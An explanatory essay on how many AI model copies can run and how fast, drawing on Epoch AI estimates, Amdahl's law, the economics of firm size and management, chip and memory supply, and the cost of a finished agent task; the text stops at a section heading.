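According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on METR's software tasks to do what takes a person an hour. At 35 tokens a second, generating that many takes between 48 minutes and 8 hours, so a copy of the model would be somewhere between slightly faster than a person and eight times slower. At translation, it would be faster than a person, because GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than one would expect from the time a person spends thinking.

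GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and later models may need fewer tokens for the same task or use more to attempt a harder one. A more useful measure is how long an agent takes to finish a job to an acceptable standard, including failed attempts, because an agent that writes four times as fast but needs four attempts saves no time.

### Paying for faster copies

Some AI companies charge extra for speed. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, which offered up to 2.5 times the usual output speed for six times the usual price per token. Suppose a job normally costs $5 and takes 50 minutes, nearly all of it spent generating text. In fast mode it would cost $30 and take 20 minutes. The customer pays an extra $25 to save half an hour, which is worthwhile if the person waiting for the answer costs more than $50 an hour, but usually not if the job runs overnight.

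Smaller models can be much faster. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model that runs on unusually large chips made by Cerebras, and said it could generate more than 1,000 tokens a second. That is nearly 120 times Epoch AI's figure for human thought. But Spark was less capable than OpenAI's larger coding model.

These speeds help in judging the forecast Dean wrote for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. He wrote in his summary that by the end of that year the leading company could run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. His more detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens (about 320 words) a second, and he expected an average of around 20 times human speed over the year.

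These numbers differ partly because they assume different speeds of human thought. Fifty times human speed is 500 words a second only if a person thinks at 600 words a minute. At the 380 words a minute that Epoch AI assumes, the table's 430 tokens a second is already about 50 times human speed.

Spark shows that a model can generate text this quickly, but not that a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of its best model at that speed. Dean's forecast depends on specialised chips and on the best model shrinking from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion within a year while becoming far more capable. Even then, the copies might not work at 50 times human speed. At 430 tokens a second, they would be between 1.5 and 15 times as fast as a person if they needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks.

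### Time spent waiting

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the equivalent point about computers in 1967, and the formula that engineers derived from it now has his name. If a share p of a project's time can be made s times faster and the rest stays the same, Amdahl's law says that the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

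1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A 100-day project might include 20 days of waiting for experiments, deliveries or approvals. If AI agents do the other 80 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, which is 3.6 times as fast overall. If they work 50 times as fast, it takes 21.6 days, which is 4.6 times as fast. However fast the agents work, the project cannot be more than five times as fast, because the 20 days of waiting remain.

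At that point, it makes more sense to shorten the wait than to buy faster copies. If the company in the example could halve its waiting time to 10 days by paying for a second set of laboratory equipment, the project would take 11.6 days instead of 21.6. The company could also run several experiments at once instead of choosing each one after seeing the last result, although some of them would turn out to be unnecessary.

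Waiting takes up a larger share of working time for an AI agent than for a human, because the agent doesn't sleep. Suppose a chemist starts a reaction at five in the afternoon, goes home, and spends the next day analysing the result and preparing another. The reaction takes 16 hours, but almost none of her working time, because it runs overnight. An AI agent that did her eight hours of work instantly would still have to wait 16 hours for each reaction. It could complete three experiments in the time she completes two, so its extra hours and speed would make the project only 1.5 times as fast.

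Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but an agent can work on other projects while it waits. A company with a thousand independent projects could therefore get much more done each year without finishing any single project much sooner. A law firm with a thousand contracts to check benefits more from this than a drug company with one promising treatment.

Money can shorten many of these waits. A company can pay for express delivery, build another laboratory or hire more people to review the agents' work. Other waits are fixed because the question is about what happens over a set period. A clinical trial that has to establish how many patients are still alive after five years takes at least five years.

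## Management, incentives and the size of human organisations

Nobody can work twice the normal hours for long, so a firm that wants much more skilled work done has to employ more people. Those people have to tell each other what they are doing, follow the same plan and care about the result. All of this gets harder as a firm grows, although Walmart manages it with about 2.1 million employees.

### Why one firm doesn't employ everyone

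In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist. Economists of his day taught that prices coordinate production by drawing people and materials to wherever they earn most, but an employee usually moves from one department to another because her boss tells her to. Coase explained that using a market is costly because a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each deal. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is especially useful when the employer doesn't yet know what work will need doing. A software company that hired a different freelancer to fix each fault in its program would spend much of its time negotiating.

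Coase then asked the opposite question: "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" He answered that organising work inside a firm also costs something, and this cost tends to rise as the firm grows. The person in charge has more to organise and makes more mistakes about where to put people and equipment. Some people also prefer working in a small business, so a large one may have to pay them more.

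A firm grows until doing one more job itself costs as much as buying it from someone else. Suppose an agency charges $10,000 to translate a manual. If a company's own staff could do it for $8,000, the company should keep the work in-house. But if its managers already oversee so many other jobs that the translation would end up costing $11,000, it should use the agency.

Coase expected the telephone to make firms larger, because managers could use it to direct people far away. In a footnote, he added that the telephone also makes it easier to buy from other firms, and that firms would shrink if this effect were stronger. Computers may have made firms smaller in this way. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) cites research from 1994 that linked information technology to smaller firms.

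### Too many colleagues to talk to

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950. If a firm with 5,000 engineers hires another thousand, the number of engineers grows by 20% but the number of pairs grows by 44%, from about 12.5 million to about 18 million.

Suppose every pair in a team has to talk for half an hour a week. In a team of ten, each person spends four and a half hours of a 40-hour week talking. In a team of 41, each person spends 20 hours talking, and the team gets 820 hours of other work done. That is the most a team of any size can do, because each further member takes up more of her colleagues' time than she adds in work of her own. In a team of 81, talking takes up everyone's whole week.

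Firms avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If a hundred people work in ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of pairs falls from 4,950 to 495. The drawback is that an engineer may never learn something important that another team knows, because neither team leader realised it mattered. Shared standards help in a similar way. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, point out that software components need far fewer connections if each connects once to a common standard instead of separately to all the others. (They founded a company that builds such systems for AI agents.)

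Fred Brooks learned about these problems while managing the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. More than a thousand people worked on it at the peak, and it came out late. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule now called Brooks's law. Newcomers need teaching, someone has to divide up the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

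Brooks admitted that he was oversimplifying when he said that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Whether it does depends on how much work is left. Suppose a manager adds five engineers to a late project that already has ten. For the first month, the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up half of an experienced engineer's time. After that, all fifteen are fully productive. If the original team needed one more month to finish, the project now takes about five days longer. If the team needed three more months, it finishes two weeks sooner. If it needed one and a half, the finish date doesn't change.

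Newcomers in the German and Swiss surveys needed almost four months to become fully productive, so the real break-even point is probably later. In computer simulations by Tarek Abdel-Hamid, adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but didn't always delay it. Brooks's law also barely applies to work that splits into independent tasks. An insurer with a backlog of ten thousand simple claims can clear it faster by hiring more people to check them.

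### What gets lost between levels

Splitting people into teams creates levels of management, and instructions can change as they pass from one level to the next. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett demonstrated this in the early twentieth century by asking eighteen people to copy a drawing of an owl, each from the previous person's copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, applied this idea to firms. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If that fraction is a at each handover, and an organisation has n levels, the share of the top manager's intentions that the production workers carry out is

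a^(n − 1)

If 90% of the original intention survives each handover from one level to the next, 59% survives the five handovers in an organisation of six levels. Information also loses detail on its way up, so the people at the top may base their instructions on a false picture. Williamson thought that these losses would happen even if everyone in the firm wanted the same thing, and that conflicting aims would make them worse.

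His model also gives a most profitable size for a firm. Suppose each manager has ten subordinates and earns 1.5 times as much as each of them. Suppose also that a production worker who did exactly what the top manager intended would produce output worth twice her wage. With 90% control at each handover, profits are as follows.

| Handovers | Production workers | Intention carried out | Profit, in production workers' wages |
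|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | 280 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | 1,360 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | 450 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 53% | −114,000 |

At 90% control, the firm is most profitable with 10,000 production workers. Raising control to 95% increases that number to ten billion, more than the number of people alive. The model assumes that a firm can hire and sell any amount without changing wages or prices, which would stop being true long before a firm reached that size. Nobody can measure control accurately enough to tell 90% from 95%, so the model can't predict how large a real firm should be. It is more useful for showing that a firm gradually loses output per worker as it grows. At 90% control, a firm with ten times as many production workers produces nine times as much.

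Economists have struggled to explain why control loss should limit a firm's size. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) describes a model by Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz in which workers slack off unless they risk losing pay. One owner can't watch a thousand people, so she hires supervisors and watches them the same way they watch the workers. Because she can repeat this at every level, the firm can grow indefinitely. The arrangement only works if people don't know when someone is watching. Otherwise, they would work only at those times, and the firm would need as many supervisors as workers.

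Supervisors can also collude with workers. In a model by the economist Jean Tirole, described by Mookherjee, a worker pays her supervisor to hide evidence that the job was easy. The owner can prevent this by rewarding supervisors who report such evidence and by reducing what the worker gains from hiding it. Both remedies can cost money, and the second also gives the worker less reason to work hard.

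Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, defend Williamson and argue further that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. They simulated an honest subordinate and an intelligent boss who slightly misunderstand each other. In their first version, confusion grew in proportion, and control varied but never collapsed. They then changed the model so that a confused request led to a disproportionately confused answer, and control collapsed within a hundred rounds of decisions in eight of ten runs. Real managers, however, can correct mistakes by visiting a factory, talking to people several levels below them or looking at the sales figures themselves.

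### Good managers and experts are scarce

A manager can direct only a limited number of people well, even if instructions reach them without error. Economists call this number the manager's span of control. In a 1978 model, Robert Lucas assumed that people differ in their talent for management and that each extra worker under the same manager adds less than the one before. In the model, the most talented people run large firms, less talented managers run smaller ones, and everyone else works for them.

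In a simple version of the model, a manager with talent x and n workers produces x·n^θ, where θ is less than 1. She hires until another worker would add less than the wage, so n is proportional to x^(1/(1 − θ)). If θ is 0.8, a manager who is 10% more talented runs a firm that is 61% larger. Small differences in talent can therefore lead to large differences in firm size, but even the best manager eventually stops hiring, and managers that talented remain scarce, as the best people in other fields do.

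A firm can use its scarce experts more efficiently by giving them only the problems that nobody else can solve. Luis Garicano developed this idea in a 2000 paper on knowledge hierarchies. Suppose each worker meets 20 problems a week and can solve 18 of them. The other two take an expert an hour each, so an expert with a 40-hour week can support 20 workers. If she solves 90% of the problems she receives, she passes on four a week. One senior expert who also spends an hour on each problem can then support ten experts and, through them, 200 workers.

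If training allows the workers to solve 19 of their 20 problems, the same senior expert can support 400 workers. Hospitals work a little like this. A nurse deals with most of what happens on a ward and calls a junior doctor when something looks wrong, and the junior doctor calls a consultant about difficult cases. The arrangement fails if the nurse doesn't recognise that something is wrong, or if listening to an explanation of the case takes the consultant as long as examining the patient herself.

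Garicano's theory also helps to explain why technologies differ in their effects on management. In a 2014 study of American and European firms, he and several colleagues found that plant managers and workers made more decisions in firms with software that gave people more information. Networks that made communication easier were associated with more decisions at headquarters, probably because people could ask a superior more readily.

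### Shared rewards and misleading targets

When a firm's partners share profits equally, each partner's reward for extra work shrinks as the firm grows. If a lawyer brings in an extra $5,000 by working all weekend, she gets $1,250 of it in a firm with four partners but only $50 in a firm with a hundred. Partners in larger firms therefore have more reason to leave extra work to their colleagues, which economists call free riding.

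Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that when a firm can observe only a team's total output, no way of dividing all of it among the members gives everyone a full incentive to work. An outside owner can solve the problem in theory by paying a bonus only if the team reaches a target and keeping the money if it doesn't. But the owner gains when the team narrowly misses, so the team may not trust her.

Team pay often works better in practice than this suggests, at least in small teams. When a garment factory in California replaced individual piece rates with pay for teams of six or seven sewing workers, productivity rose by about 14%. Many of the most productive workers were among the first to join, even though they had to share their earnings with the team. Colleagues in a small team can see who isn't trying and can teach each other, which is much harder among 5,000 engineers in twelve offices.

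Instead of sharing rewards, a firm can pay each person for her own work, but only if it can measure that work. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that in jobs with several tasks, paying for the ones that are easy to count can lead people to neglect the others. The American bank Wells Fargo gave its branch staff demanding sales targets, and in 2017 it said that they might have opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without proper permission from customers. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus when the most important part of a job is hard to measure, as it is in much skilled work.

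Managers respond to measurements too. Suppose a manager's grade depends on how many people report to her, and new software could do the work of five of her twenty staff. If she admits this, she loses five posts and perhaps her grade. She can instead say that she needs all twenty to check the software's results, and her boss probably can't tell whether that's true. The owners then pay five unnecessary salaries, and other managers learn to make similar claims.

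In 1955, the historian C. Northcote Parkinson joked that officials want more subordinates and then make work for each other. He wrote that the number of large warships in Britain's navy fell from 62 to 20 between 1914 and 1928, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569. The numbers alone don't prove that he was right about the motive, because ships were also becoming more complicated and some of the extra officials may have been useful.

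### A management trial in Indian textile plants

It's hard to tell from ordinary business records how much management matters, because well-managed firms may also have better workers or luckier locations. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of management in a randomised trial of 17 textile firms near Mumbai, with 28 plants between them. Consultants spent a month examining the treatment and control plants and recommending changes. They then spent four more months helping only the treatment plants adopt the changes.

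The consultants worked on 38 management practices, most of them simple. Plants began to maintain machines on a schedule, record defects, meet to discuss their causes, and track the yarn in their storerooms. Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year, with fewer defects and less unused stock. The researchers estimated that these gains were worth about $300,000 a year per plant. The trial was small, but collecting weekly data over a long period made its results more precise.

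Bloom and colleagues found that owners rarely gave important decisions to managers from outside the family, which helps explain why well-run firms had not grown and driven the others out of business, even though such simple practices were so profitable. Owners worried that outsiders would steal, and Indian courts were too slow to offer much protection. An owner with three capable brothers or sons could run four plants. The number of male relatives available to manage plants predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did.

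This finding about families comes from comparing firms and interviewing owners, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the randomised result. But the trial gave it some support, since the treated firms opened more plants over the next three years, perhaps because better records let owners check on a plant without being there. About nine years after the trial, the original plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted but were still better managed than the comparison plants.

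The owners in Mumbai found it unusually hard to expand their firms, partly because they could not rely on the courts to recover stolen money. Where employers can expect to recover it, they can trust strangers with more, which makes it much easier for a firm to have more managers than the owner has relatives.

### How some employers passed a million staff

Walmart, Amazon and England's National Health Service each employ more than a million people. They manage this partly by reducing how much coordination they need.

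In the 1920s, the American companies DuPont and General Motors reorganised into divisions. If a company puts all its factories under one boss and all its salespeople under another, its top managers have to settle many disputes. If each division has its own factories and salespeople, the head of the division can settle these disputes instead. Headquarters then decides how much money each division gets and judges it by its profit, which is why companies call such a division a profit centre.

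A profit target is also less likely than detailed instructions to be distorted as it passes down a hierarchy. In a survey covering 215 departments, the practice of judging people by their results passed through three levels of management with little loss, while the way managers supervised people's behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. But a division head with a profit target can raise this year's profit by skipping maintenance or refusing to help another division, as Holmström and Milgrom's argument would predict.

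Berkshire Hathaway, the American investment company, is more decentralised than most companies. It employs nearly 400,000 people in dozens of businesses, including a railway and several insurers, and had fewer than 30 people at its headquarters in 2024. It avoids most of the work of coordinating so many people by letting the businesses run largely independently. Van Zandt and Radner point out that a large firm can't solve all its problems this way, because if its parts deal with each other only as separate companies would, it has in effect become several small firms.

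Oliver Williamson later asked why a large firm couldn't do at least as well as a collection of small ones by leaving its divisions alone and intervening only when that would help. He answered that headquarters can't credibly promise to do this. A division head who expects her bosses to take her profits or overrule her will not behave like the owner of an independent company.

Software widens a manager's span of control, mostly for work that a computer can measure. Walmart's headquarters can see what each shop sold yesterday without waiting for reports to pass through several levels, and software in Amazon's warehouses directs workers to the next item to collect. Software helps less with a lawyer's advice or an engineer's design, because someone has to understand the work to judge it.

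A strong culture can replace some supervision, because people who share habits and standards can guess what their colleagues would want. But it can be hard to copy, even within one company. In 1984 Toyota reopened a General Motors car factory in Fremont, California, as a joint venture with the company. The venture hired mostly former workers from the factory, which had been known for absenteeism and poor quality. By the end of 1986, the plant was more productive than any other General Motors factory. Yet General Motors took many years to spread the same methods to its other plants, even though its own managers had worked at Fremont.

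### When size helps

Large organisations can also have an advantage in processing information. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) models managers as processors that can each handle only a limited amount of information at a time, and asks how many managers a firm needs and how long it must wait for a decision.

Suppose a firm needs to add up 1,000 sales reports, and a manager can add one figure per minute. One manager needs about 1,000 minutes. A hundred managers can each add ten reports in ten minutes and then combine their totals in pairs, which takes seven more rounds of one minute each, so they finish in 17 minutes. With 10,000 reports and 1,000 managers, the job takes 20 minutes. A firm ten times as large, with the same number of managers per report, waits only three minutes longer.

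*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), which models firms that can copy AI workers, cites Radner for the result that efficient information processing can bring increasing returns to scale, meaning that a firm with twice as many workers can produce more than twice as much. However, Radner and Van Zandt (1992) found that returns could range from increasing to sharply decreasing, depending on how closely related the pieces of information behind a decision are and how serious mistakes would be.

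Their later paper explains why. Suppose a company has to decide how much to produce for a hundred shops, and its forecast for each shop is typically wrong by ten units. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel out, and the forecast for all the shops together is wrong by about 100 units instead of 1,000. A large company can also use one piece of research, such as a forecast of next winter's weather, in all of its shops. Both effects favour large companies, but combining reports takes time, and some of the figures are out of date by the time headquarters has a total.

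This delay matters little to a company that sells salt, because people buy about the same amount every week, but it matters more to a fashion company whose customers change their minds in days. A larger firm doesn't always have to decide more slowly, because headquarters can use recent figures from a few important shops and older ones from the rest. In some versions of Van Zandt and Radner's model, a firm keeps benefiting from growth, while in others delay eventually outweighs the benefits and several independent firms do better than one.

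### A slope whose steepness depends on the work

These mechanisms make each additional employee somewhat less useful, but none of them sets a maximum number of employees. A firm can accept the lost usefulness if size brings enough other savings. A large retailer, for example, can buy more cheaply from suppliers and spread the cost of its software over more shops.

The slope is gentle when work is easy to measure and divide. The people running one Walmart shop don't need to know much about what happens in another, and most of the company's two million employees do jobs they can learn in weeks. The slope is steeper for skilled work, which is often hard to measure and depends on what colleagues are doing. Some organisations that do skilled work are still very large. Tata Consultancy Services had almost 600,000 employees in 2022, working on many separate projects for different clients. England's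 health service employs about 1.5 million people, including many doctors and nurses, but divides most of them among roughly two hundred trusts that manage their own hospitals and clinics.

Even where the difficulty of managing a larger firm stops it from growing, the industry can still use more skilled people. If a law firm becomes unmanageable at 5,000 lawyers, another 5,000 can work for a competitor. Adding people is harder when a single project needs thousands of them to keep adjusting to each other's work, as OS/360 did. Moving half of them to another company would add a contract between the two halves without removing their need to talk. For such a project, more money can pay for better managers, cleaner divisions between the parts and an earlier start, but it may not make the last thousand people useful.

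## How many AI copies can run, and what their work costs

A company that can't find or manage another thousand engineers may prefer to run another thousand copies of an AI model. Making the copies takes almost no time or money, but running them takes chips, memory and electricity, which the company pays for every hour, much as it pays wages.

### Copying a model and running it

A 100-gigabit network connection can copy the 500-gigabyte file for the open model Kimi K2.6 in 40 seconds, and a cloud company charges around $10 a month to store it. But the model has to run on chips to do any work, and a rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws about 130 kilowatts, based on the server power listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In theory, the rack can run 870 copies at once when inputs are short, which is about 150 watts per copy, somewhat more than a human body uses. With the longer inputs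 typical of agents, the number falls to 130, at about a kilowatt each.

The developer also has to recover the cost of training. Suppose a model costs T to train and c to do what a person does in an hour, and the person earns w. For q hours of work, the model costs T + cq and people cost wq. Both running costs and wages grow in proportion to the work, so the model is cheaper overall once

q > T / (w − c)

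If training a model costs $1 billion, and the model does an hour of human work for $5 instead of $75, it has to do about 14 million hours of work before the savings cover the cost of training. That is a year's work for about 7,000 people. OpenAI, with around a billion users, can reach that total, but has to do so quickly because a better model usually comes out within months.

### Epoch AI's seven million digital workers

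In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many people it would take to match OpenAI's computers on the tasks that GPT-5 could do. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had chips equivalent to 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for computing capacity, and used about 480,000 of them for inference. At full speed, these could perform about 8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. Chips running a language model typically achieve between 5% and 30% of their rated speed, so Epoch AI used about 10^25 operations a day.

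GPT-5 probably needs between 100 billion and 600 billion operations to generate a token. If so, OpenAI's chips could generate between 17 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI also estimated daily output from usage. People were probably exchanging 4 billion messages a day with ChatGPT, at about 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for companies that use the model in their own software gives 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

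The number of workers this represents depends on how many tokens correspond to a person's working day. Epoch AI estimated that number in two ways, from human thinking speed and from the number of tokens GPT-5 used on METR's software tasks.

| What an eight-hour day corresponds to | Tokens per day | Workers matched by 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 79 million |
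| METR tasks, at 100,000 tokens per hour of human work | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, at 1 million tokens per hour of human work | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Combining these figures gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is more than three times Walmart's workforce. But GPT-5 couldn't have replaced 7 million workers, because nearly every skilled job includes tasks that it couldn't do. OpenAI was also using most of this capacity to answer ChatGPT users' questions, so it would have had to turn customers away to use the chips for other work.

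Dividing 7 million workers by 480,000 chips gives about 15 workers per H100, but the interval is wide enough that the figure could be anywhere from one to several hundred.

### Counting from the brain or from a training run

Some researchers instead divide the available computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would run only about 100,000 brains. That is a seventieth of Epoch AI's median (Epoch AI gives the gap as 500-fold, which seems to be a mistake). A digital brain could work all day and so replace three people working eight-hour shifts, but this narrows the gap only slightly.

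Nobody knows how much computation the brain does. Joe Carlsmith, who studied the question for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought 10^15 operations a second was probably enough to match it, but also took values from 10^13 to 10^17 seriously. OpenAI could run the equivalent of 12 million brains at the low end of that range and about 1,200 at the high end.

GPT-5 needs at most about 5 × 10^12 operations a second to generate text at the speed of human thought, at least 200 times fewer than 10^15. The brain method is therefore a poor guide to how many copies of today's models can run. It was more useful when nobody could count the tokens a capable AI would need, and it may still help forecast AI that works very differently from a language model.

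Another method is to assume that a company will run its new model on the same chips that trained it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, while generating text takes about two. The computation used to train a model on D tokens could therefore generate about 3D tokens. The model's size cancels out because the computation per token is proportional to it in both cases.

If a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days, the same chips could generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 450 billion a day. That would match 1.9 million workers at human thinking speed, or 56,000 to 560,000 at GPT-5's rates on METR's tasks. The real number would probably be lower, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training.

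Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a calculation of this kind to estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each producing 10 words a second. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that AI would do the work of perhaps 100 million people soon after it could do most remote jobs. He assumed that companies would buy far more chips while the cost of each token stayed about the same. Such estimates differ mainly in how many chips they assume and how many tokens they equate with an hour of human work. If a future model needs ten times as many tokens to do the same job, the same chips can replace only a tenth as many people.

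### How many chips AI companies have

The chip count has risen since Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. About half were for inference. At 15 workers per chip, those inference chips would match about 13 million people. This update is rough because OpenAI's newer models may need more or less computing power for the same work.

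OpenAI doesn't publish its number of chips, but it disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Epoch AI calculated that this could power 1.3 million H100 chips, each drawing about 1.45 kilowatts including its share of the servers' power. A newer GB200 chip draws about 2.1 kilowatts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a fleet of only GB200s would be equivalent to 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI has a mixture of chips. Epoch AI's separate estimate, based on the company's reported $16.3 billion of spending on cloud computing, was equivalent to 1.64 million H100s, which is between those two figures.

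At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had computing power equal to about 1.58 million Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million, Meta's main AI lab 1 million, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 0.6 million. Together with a fifth lab, they had about 6 million. That was probably less than half of the world's working supply, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates at 12–16 million. Cloud companies, smaller developers and systems that recommend videos or advertisements used much of the rest.

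If all 16 million chips ran a model like GPT-5, they could match about 230 million workers on the tasks the model can do. That is around 6% of the world's 3.6 billion workers, and running the model on every chip would leave none for training the next one.

The leading AI companies use less than half of the world's AI chips, so their computing power can grow faster than the world's supply for a few years. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another data centre. The deal added nothing to the world's total computing power, just as buying a rival firm to get its engineers doesn't increase the total number of engineers.

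Epoch AI illustrates how long AI companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's computing power, and their total quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% after five years. After that, their computing power can hardly grow faster than chipmakers and builders add capacity.

### Supply and demand for tokens

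The world's supply of tokens is growing much faster than the human workforce. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, so it doubles about every seven months. The human workforce grows by around 1% a year, so it would take about 70 years to double. But demand for tokens seems to be growing even faster than supply. The number of tokens Google processes grew about tenfold in a year, as did a separate estimate for all providers.

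Epoch AI calculated that the world's newest Nvidia chips, which make up about 40% of total computing power, could generate up to 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. The total falls to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input and to 500 million with 128,000, which an agent working on a large program can easily reach.

Epoch AI estimated possible demand by looking at some of the heaviest users. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as much as employees at Meta and Apple do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could easily meet this demand if the inputs were short, but might not if the inputs were long.

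If demand for tokens grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year. At those rates, demand of 1 billion tokens a second would catch up with a capacity of 6 billion in about 20 months. Customers can't use more tokens than the chips can generate, so either the price rises or providers ration them. Anthropic has already reduced customers' quotas at busy times, and by May 2026 the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

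These growth rates are uncertain. Google's total includes short search summaries from small models, so it is a poor measure of demand for the best ones. A price rise would also make some customers switch to smaller models, which keep improving. In a shortage, the most capable models would probably go to the customers that gain the most from them, such as software companies.

A firm that hires more engineers often has to raise everyone's pay, but renting more chips doesn't usually raise the price of its existing ones straight away. A company with a three-year contract keeps paying the agreed price for those chips until the contract is up for renewal, even if new ones cost 30% more.

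### What holds back the supply of chips

New data centres need several things that manufacturers can't quickly make more of, including the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory. In October 2025, SK Hynix said it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. A new memory factory takes at least two years to build and equip, so a buyer who offers more money this year mostly gets chips that would otherwise have gone to another buyer.

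Getting electricity can take just as long. A large data centre may wait years for a grid connection, and companies that want to generate their own power face a long queue for gas turbines. OpenAI has forecast that its capacity will reach the low tens of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.

Data centres can be built quickly. Elon Musk's company xAI said it had the first part of its Colossus data centre running in 122 days, partly because it moved into an existing factory. But construction at this scale needs thousands of electricians, and their apprenticeships in the United States last four or five years, so growth in the number of AI copies depends partly on how fast new electricians can be trained.

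Money may eventually become the tightest constraint. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading companies could no longer take a larger share of the chips, spending would have to more than double every year for their computing power to keep quadrupling. Even doubling every year would take spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world output. Investors would pay for that only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster.

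Epoch AI (2026) reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales kept growing at that rate, growth in the total stock would also slow towards 2.5-fold a year, which is still far faster than a country can increase its number of engineers. Buyers can't get many more chips next month at any price, but over several years the main limit is cost.

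### The cost of a finished task

A company that uses an agent wants a finished task, and not every attempt produces one. Suppose each attempt costs r to run and k to check, and succeeds with probability p. If the checker recognises every failure and the attempts are independent, the company needs 1/p attempts on average, so a finished task costs

(r + k) / p

An agent that costs $5 to run and $20 to check per attempt, and succeeds half the time, costs $50 per finished task. Halving the running cost reduces that only to $45. Raising the success rate to 80% instead reduces it to about $31, and cutting the cost of checking to $5 instead reduces it to $20.

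Trying again doesn't always work. If an agent fails because it doesn't understand an old accounting program, it may fail in the same way every time. A company might instead let the agent try once and give the job to a person if it fails. If the person costs h, the expected cost is r + k + (1 − p)h, which is less than h when

p × h > r + k

If running the agent and checking its work costs the same $25, and a person would charge $75 for the task, the agent is worth trying if it succeeds more than a third of the time.

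Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with a software engineer who earns $50 to $100 an hour. At $10 per million output tokens, the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 used on METR's tasks would cost $1 to $10. This comparison leaves out the cost of checking the model's work, of failed attempts, and of the text the model has to read.

Input can be a large part of an agent's cost. A model doesn't retain earlier steps on its own, so at each step the agent normally resends everything it has read and written. Providers store a processed version of the repeated text, called cached input, and charge less for it. In the coding runs analysed in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached input made up 90% of the tokens at the model's lowest thinking effort but 27% of the cost. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost.

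These shares come from another model, Kimi K3, but if output were also about half of GPT-5's bill, Epoch AI's $1 to $10 would become $2 to $20. If each attempt cost $20 to check and half of them failed, a finished hour of work would cost between $44 and $80, roughly as much as the engineer charges. With an automatic test that cost almost nothing, it would cost between $4 and $40. The agent's advantage therefore depends largely on the cost of checking its work.

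### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

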